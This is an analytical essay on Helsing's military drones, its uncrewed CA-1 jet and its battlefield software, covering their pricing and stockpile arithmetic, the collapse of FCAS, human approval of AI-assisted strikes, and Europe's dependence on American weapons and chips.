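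### Price

Karpyuk told Bloomberg in April 2025 that an HF-1 cost €16,700, while a similar drone cost no more than €2,200. Terminal Autonomy had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800. If both HF-1 figures are right, about nine-tenths of the price was for what Helsing added. Brünjes denied that the drone cost so much but declined to give a price. He said the German and Ukrainian defense ministries had accepted Helsing's pricing, and that drones with its software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their cost.

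The HF-1 is the better buy only where cheap drones nearly always miss, perhaps because of jamming or distance, or where trained crews are scarcer than drones. At Karpyuk's price and his later figure of a 50% hit rate, each HF-1 hit costs €33,400. The €2,200 drone would match that if about one in 15 hit.

The New York Times put the HX-2's price at about €17,500 in July 2026, according to Петрова (2026), in *NYT узнала о секретном заводе в Германии, производящем БПЛА для ВСУ*, a summary in a Russian state newspaper. Helsing says only that the drone costs less than the Lancet, a comparable Russian drone. The German contract looks much more expensive. Großwald put the initial purchase at 4,300 HX-2s for about €270 million, or roughly €63,000 each, although the number is missing from the contract documents the Financial Times obtained. The contract presumably also pays for launchers, training,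 testing and support, which could explain much of the gap.

Another new supplier charges a similar amount. Meduza's *Germany begins mass production of attack drones for Ukraine* (2026) reports that the German government has ordered more than 5,000 drones for Ukraine from a joint venture between the German-American company Auterion and Ukraine's Airlogix for about €300 million. That is just under €60,000 each, but one of the two models can fly 1,500 kilometres. Helsing has shown that it can make a fairly cheap drone, but not that governments pay much less for it than they would for a competitor's.

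### The stockpile calculation

At the press day, Helsing's team argued that Germany needs far more drones. Citing a briefing, it said the German army would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a full-scale war with Russia and would need a 60-day supply, or 120,000, while production increased. The team also expected Russia to destroy 40% to 50% of the stock in the first hours. To have 120,000 left, the army would need to start with 200,000 at the lower loss rate or 240,000 at the higher one.

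Brünjes said the first factory could increase its output from 450 HX-2s a month to 1,000, and that a planned second plant would raise Helsing's capacity to 2,500. At those rates, and with nothing going to Ukraine, building the stock would take:

| Stock | 450 a month | 1,000 a month | 2,500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 22 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| 200,000 | 37 years | 17 years | 7 years |
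| 240,000 | 44 years | 20 years | 8 years |

The latest output figure Helsing has given, several hundred drones a month, is closest to the first column. The 4,300 drones in the initial German purchase would last just over two days.

The estimate of need is probably too high, because it treats "up to" 2,000 a day as the average for two months and assumes no new production. The army could also reduce the early losses by spreading its stores over more sites, which might cost less than buying 80,000 to 120,000 spare drones. Helsing sells the product, and the published account does not say who gave the briefing. Still, even a tenth of the 200,000 would keep the first factory busy for 20 months at full capacity, so there is a shortage even on much more modest assumptions.

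Buying the whole stock at once would be a mistake. Brünjes said that conditions on the Ukrainian battlefield change about every two weeks. Software updates can address some of those changes, but they can't replace an outdated radio or an ageing battery. Factories that could expand quickly would be more useful than a full warehouse, but a country would need some of both, because replacing 2,000 drones a day takes 60,000 a month, 24 times the planned capacity of Helsing's two plants.

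The cost is also far beyond what parliament has approved. 200,000 drones would cost €3.5 billion at €17,500 each, or €12.6 billion at €63,000 each.

### Who carries the risk

Helsing's team said that self-funding moves risk from government to the company and its investors, which is largely true for development. The €3.4 billion in the headline of Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* is apparently the private money Helsing has raised, more than 12 times the initial German contract. If the HX-2 fails to qualify, investors will have paid for much of the design and the factory.

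The German government took on more risk when it bought the drones. It financed the HF-1 while the drone was still new, and if 40% of the roughly 1,950 delivered were unused in November 2025, about 780 were in storage. At Karpyuk's disputed price, those had cost €13 million. That is a small sum for a war, and some of the drones may have flown since. But although private money funded the research, the government still paid for drones before Ukraine needed them.

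Investors also expect sales of successful drones to cover the cost of products that fail. The difference in price between the bare HF-1 airframe and the finished drone suggests that governments repay the research through the price. They avoid paying directly for failed projects, but they see less of what the supplier spends.

Germany's 2026 order protects the state better because the ministry can leave the contract under defined conditions, series purchases depend on qualification, and parliament must approve any further spending. A government could demand the same terms from a prime, although a company without investors willing to pay for development might refuse them. The state risks delay as well as money. The brigade in Lithuania is due to be fully operational by the end of 2027, and Helsing's investors cannot make up the lost time if its drones arrive late. Buying from Stark and Rheinmetall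 as well reduces that risk, but Germany then has to pay for three sets of tests.

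## European combat aircraft and battlefield software as a test of independence

Combat aircraft and battlefield software are a harder test of European independence than strike drones, since drone hardware is simple and several European companies make it. Many European air forces have bought the American F-35, and NATO uses Palantir's software. Helsing wants to offer a European alternative with an uncrewed jet, software to connect such jets to other aircraft, and a platform called Clarity that finds targets in large amounts of data.

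### An uncrewed jet

Helsing unveiled the CA-1 Europa in September 2025 at Grob Aircraft, its Bavarian subsidiary. Breaking Defense's *Germany’s Helsing unveils AI enabled CA-1 Europa UCAV* (2025) noted that the company showed a full-size "design study" rather than a working aircraft. The finished jet would weigh three to five tons and fly a little below the speed of sound. An AI pilot called Centaur would fly it alone, in a swarm or beside crewed fighters, on missions that include strikes deep in enemy territory. Helsing wants the jet to be cheap enough to build in large numbers and to lose in combat. Army Recognition's *CA-1 Europa Germany's UCAV brings autonomous collaborative combat at scale to Europe* reports that Helsing has described the price only as a fraction of a modern fighter's, and puts the planned investment at several hundred million euros.

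Reil said at the unveiling that Europe must not "become dependent on third parties" for uncrewed fighters, according to Helsing (2025). Grob is developing and testing the aircraft, and the German sensor maker Hensoldt joined as a partner in February 2026. Helsing plans a first flight in 2027 and has promised a production version within four years of the unveiling, or by 2029. That would put about two years between first flight and service, compared with about nine for the Eurofighter. A small uncrewed jet is much simpler to develop, but the schedule leaves little time to recover from a failed test.

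So far the CA-1 has fought only in simulators. Rhein-Zeitung's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten* (2026) reported that the simulated jet shot down human pilots in a demonstration Helsing gave in September 2026 for Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. At the July 2025 press day, journalists had watched AI jets beat two retired fighter pilots. Stephanie Lingemann, who heads Helsing's air work, told them that an AI pilot can collect a million flight hours in 72 hours, while an experienced human retires with about 5,000, according to Resilience Media. Hours collected that fast must come from a simulator, so the AI pilot also learns any mistakes in the simulator.

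Helsing and Saab provided better evidence in 2025, when they demonstrated Centaur on a real Gripen fighter. But the Gripen was already a proven aircraft, and nobody yet knows how the CA-1's airframe, engine and radio links will perform.

Airbus (2026) announced that it also wants to offer the German air force an operational uncrewed jet by 2029. It bought two Valkyries, made by the American company Kratos, and is fitting them with its own European mission system. Airbus has less risk of delay because it starts with an existing aircraft, but Washington could withhold parts or export licences. Helsing's CA-1 therefore does more for independence if both jets arrive on time. The case for it is weaker if it is several years late, because Reil himself argues that software now matters more than the machine that carries it, and the Airbus version would already have European software.

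### The combat cloud after FCAS

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was meant to give France, Germany and Spain a new fighter, drones to fly with it, and a combat cloud, the software that lets aircraft, drones and sensors share data during a mission. France and Germany launched the €100 billion project in 2017, and it effectively ended on 8 June 2026, according to ICDS (2026). Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain on the fighter, and France's Dassault could not agree on who would lead the work, and the rest of the program stalled along with the fighter. The Berlin think tank DGAP traces some of the friction to Spain's entry, which reduced each country's share to a third and forced the companies to renegotiate.

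FCAS failed because two European companies each wanted control and their governments could not make them compromise. This makes it an awkward case for Reil, since neither the United States nor a lack of ambition caused the failure. Even after the invasion of Ukraine and American disengagement, joint European development "remains fraught with difficulty", as Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) puts it. The CA-1 avoids disputes over control because a single company designs the whole product, but other countries then get less of the work and have less reason to buy it.

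In November 2025, Germany revealed a fallback, the Combat Fighter System Nucleus (CFSN), a national project to keep German companies working together if FCAS broke up. Three weeks after FCAS collapsed, Stan (2026) reported in *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* that Berlin was planning a contract of about €580 million for Helsing to build the software. The report relied on documents that Politico had seen, and "lands" was premature because the contract was still only planned.

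The Bundestag's budget committee approved CFSN in July 2026, but at just over €220 million, according to CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026). That sum also pays for two experimental uncrewed aircraft and two ground control stations, and Helsing is developing the software with other German companies, so Helsing's share is smaller. The missing €360 million may be for later phases, which would presumably need further approval. The armed forces' press office gave no signing date for Helsing's contract, but some agreement was presumably in force by early November, because Helsing had by then handed over the source code of the central software, MissionOSBw.

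The handover matters more than the price because the German state now holds the code and can use, change and develop it for future weapons without being tied to Helsing. Other companies can add radar or autonomy modules through open interfaces. This protection depends on the state's ability to find engineers who understand the code, and companies may keep their modules' code private. Still, holding the code secures Germany's independence more directly than the nationality of Helsing's shareholders does.

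### Clarity and Palantir

Helsing launched Clarity on 11 November 2026 as a rival to Palantir's Maven Smart System, which NATO bought. The software takes in satellite and drone data, public sources, written reports and data from a unit's existing systems. Hundreds of AI agents, each handling a specialised task, search this material in parallel for enemy equipment and positions. They share an ontology, a common scheme for describing objects and their relations, so they can match a vehicle in a drone video with the same vehicle in a written report. An operator reviews the evidence and decides what to attack, and Clarity then prepares the data a suitable weapon needs.

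Helsing has not disclosed any military customers or when the system will enter service, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*. Stenlund (2026), citing the Financial Times in *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem*, reports that Helsing has tested the technology in Ukraine. Germany is expected to give trial contracts to Helsing and three or four other European companies. Maven is far ahead. According to the same article, it helped American forces carry out more than 1,000 attacks on the first day of the war against Iran.

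Ukraine's own DELTA system, like Palantir's products, shows that such software can work at scale. The country's defense ministry said in August 2025 that DELTA was in use at all levels of its forces and supported the targeting of more than 2,000 enemy assets a day, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026). Helsing's chief technology officer, Robert Fink, helped build Palantir, which shows that a latecomer can hire people with American experience. But Scherf says that Clarity took hundreds of millions of euros and work going back to 2021.

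Scherf's main selling point for Clarity is control. The software runs on computers the customer owns, and the customer has authority over its data, the installed AI models and the system's operation. Palantir similarly says that neither it nor anyone else can read a customer's data without the customer's instruction, or lock a customer out of software that runs locally, according to *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026). If that is true, Washington could not switch off a German installation overnight.

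Washington could still cut off the updates. Battlefield software needs new models whenever the enemy changes its camouflage or equipment, and Palantir would need American permission to supply them in a dispute. Helsing develops Clarity's models in Europe, so a German customer would be safer. A Swedish customer would gain less, because Helsing is based in Munich and Berlin could restrict its exports. Neither country would be fully independent without the source code and people able to work on it. Helsing has handed over the code for MissionOSBw, but the control it has promised Clarity's customers does not include the source code.

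### Who decides how much autonomy a weapon has

Reil's idea of sovereignty includes ethics. In October 2025 he said that Europe must be able to control "what degree of autonomy" it is "prepared to accept", Resilience Media reported. Helsing's engineers can decide, for example, whether a drone may attack after losing its radio link, what level of confidence the software needs to label something a tank, and how much evidence the operator sees. A state that cannot inspect or change the software has to accept its supplier's choices or not use the weapon. This would be a good argument for technological sovereignty even if the United States were a perfectly reliable ally.

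Helsing says a person must approve every attack. Simon Brünjes, who heads its land division, told journalists in July 2025 that removing the person would be technically possible, but that the company had decided against it on moral grounds. Near the front in Ukraine, he had seen targets close to kindergartens and civilian traffic. He added that a full-scale war with Russia or China would raise a different question, because Europe could lose if it could not match an enemy without such limits.

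His remark is candid, and many officers would probably agree with it. But it means the rule is least secure in the very war Reil wants Europe to prepare for. The rule is also a company policy, although by Reil's own principle democratic societies should make the decision.

European ownership usefully puts the company within reach of European courts and parliaments, but it does not determine whether the software needs human approval. European owners could choose full autonomy, and an American supplier could accept a contract that requires human approval. A government gains control by writing the rule itself and being able to check and change the software that has to follow it. Clarity would help with the checking because it records the name of the person who made each decision. Linnemann (2026) points out in *Clarity* that it remains open how much of the responsibility then falls on that operator.

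Human approval can also become a formality. A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people share the work, but faster software will put pressure on all of them to approve faster. In February 2026, an American strike on a school in Iran killed many people, and the Financial Times linked Maven to the targeting. Palantir blamed human error rather than AI. If Palantir is right, human control did not prevent the strike, and European software would not remove that problem.

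The CA-1 will make the rule harder to keep. TWZ's *Helsing’s CA-1 Drone Is An MQ-28 Ghost Bat Lookalike* noted that it is unclear to what extent the jet will fly missions without human involvement. A commander can approve a strike on a fixed target before takeoff, but in an air battle beyond the range of a reliable radio link, a jet that must wait for permission to shoot may be lost. Governments should decide what the jet may do in that situation before they buy it, since the decision affects its design.

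### Engines, chips and explosives

Reil has called for "actually controlling the whole technology", but no European weapon comes close to that. Some parts are much easier to replace than others.

Explosives are among the easier foreign dependencies to reduce, because their chemistry is old and widely understood. In June 2026 Helsing signed a memorandum with Eurenco, a French explosives maker, to supply European warheads for the HX-2, built first to French requirements. Buyers of explosives now commonly wait 12 to 24 months, according to Helsing (2026). The company said the deal would reduce its dependence on suppliers outside Europe, though it did not name them. Helsing is also continuing its partnership with Instalaza, a Spanish company, so the agreement adds a second European source. Other companies and governments can respond to a foreign supply chain in the same way, by finding the part,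 paying a European manufacturer to make it and keeping more than one supplier. But signing a memorandum does not mean that the warheads have been delivered.

Fighter engines are much harder. In RUSI's *FCAS*, the analysts Christoph Bergs and Linus Terhorst doubted in April 2026 that Germany could build a new fighter alone. Germany has not developed a fighter and its engine outside a multinational program since 1945. They wrote that, within NATO, the expertise to build such an engine is mainly in the United States, Britain and France. They also questioned whether German defense budgets, which depend on borrowing, would last as long as the program. Their doubts concern a large crewed fighter, and the CA-1 can use a smaller, simpler engine. But the CA-1 is meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, including the American F-35A, according to AVweb's *New 36-Foot Combat Drone Revealed*, so it would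 not end the dependence on them.

The engine problem also shows that European and national sovereignty are different aims. Europe as a whole can make fighter engines, but Germany needs British or French permission to use them, and the collapse of FCAS shows how hard that permission is to get.

All of Europe depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips. American companies design most of the processors used to train large AI models, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Helsing can stockpile chips or choose less advanced ones for its drones, but a war over Taiwan, which its founders expected when they started the company, would directly disrupt its AI development. Drone makers also depend on Chinese parts. Helsing board member Jeannette zu Fürstenberg called these dependencies "critical to resolve" and said that Germany has many of the component manufacturers needed to expand drone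 production. Motors and electronics are therefore a more realistic place to start reducing dependence than leading-edge chips.

### The case for buying American

Fürstenberg's exception for the Patriot and the F-35 amounts to a rule that Europe should buy American where it has no credible supplier of its own. The rule is sensible for this year's purchases, but following it for decades would keep Europe dependent, because European suppliers rarely emerge in a market where nobody intends to buy from them.

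The German government followed her rule in July 2026, when it agreed a memorandum with Washington on buying Tomahawk cruise missiles and their ground-based launchers. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the purchase would close "an important strategic gap", according to Noll (2026), in *EU defense remains heavily reliant on the United States*. The European alternatives will take years:

| American system | European alternative | Expected |
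|---|---|---|
| Patriot air defense | SAMP/T NG (France and Italy) | First units from 2027 |
| Patriot air defense | IRIS-T SLX (Germany) | From 2029 |
| Starlink | IRIS² satellite network | 2030 |
| AWACS radar aircraft | Saab's GlobalEye | Possibly 2030 |
| Tomahawk | Missiles from ELSA, a six-government project | 2030s |

These dates are the best argument for continuing to buy from the United States. If Russia attacks within a few years, as Reil fears it may, a European missile that arrives in 2034 would come too late. Even in 2034, it would need satellites and command systems to find its targets, and many of those are still American.

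Common equipment is another advantage, because air forces flying the same fighter can share spare parts, training and bases, and headquarters running the same software can exchange data without translating it. Palantir warned that debates about sovereignty could leave Europe unprepared if they delayed proven systems. American manufacturers can also spread development costs over much larger orders. FCAS, at €100 billion, would have cost nearly twice what Germany plans to spend on all military procurement in 2027.

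Reil has not answered these points one by one, but his statements suggest a reply. American weapons are available only if Washington agrees to deliver them. Allies can also work together without buying from one company. Helsing says Clarity follows NATO standards and can connect to weapons from any maker. Reil would say that Europe should build cheaper weapons that rely on software rather than copy expensive American ones. Each large American purchase also takes money from the European successor and commits an army to decades of American parts and upgrades.

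The reply is convincing for software and uncrewed aircraft. The products are new, no air force has spent decades training on them, and a German government that waits until 2029 for the CA-1 still has its crewed fighters. The reply is much weaker for Tomahawk and Patriot, because refusing to buy them would leave a gap that no start-up can fill. For those weapons, a government can reduce the risk by ordering the European successor at the same time and buying only as many American weapons as it needs until the successor arrives.

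Building American weapons in Europe only partly reduces Europe's dependence on the United States. Lockheed Martin and Rheinmetall signed a memorandum in July 2026 to produce ATACMS, an American ballistic missile, in Germany. A German factory would shorten the wait for missiles and add to European stocks. But the design would remain American, and the US government would probably keep some control over exports and changes to the missile.
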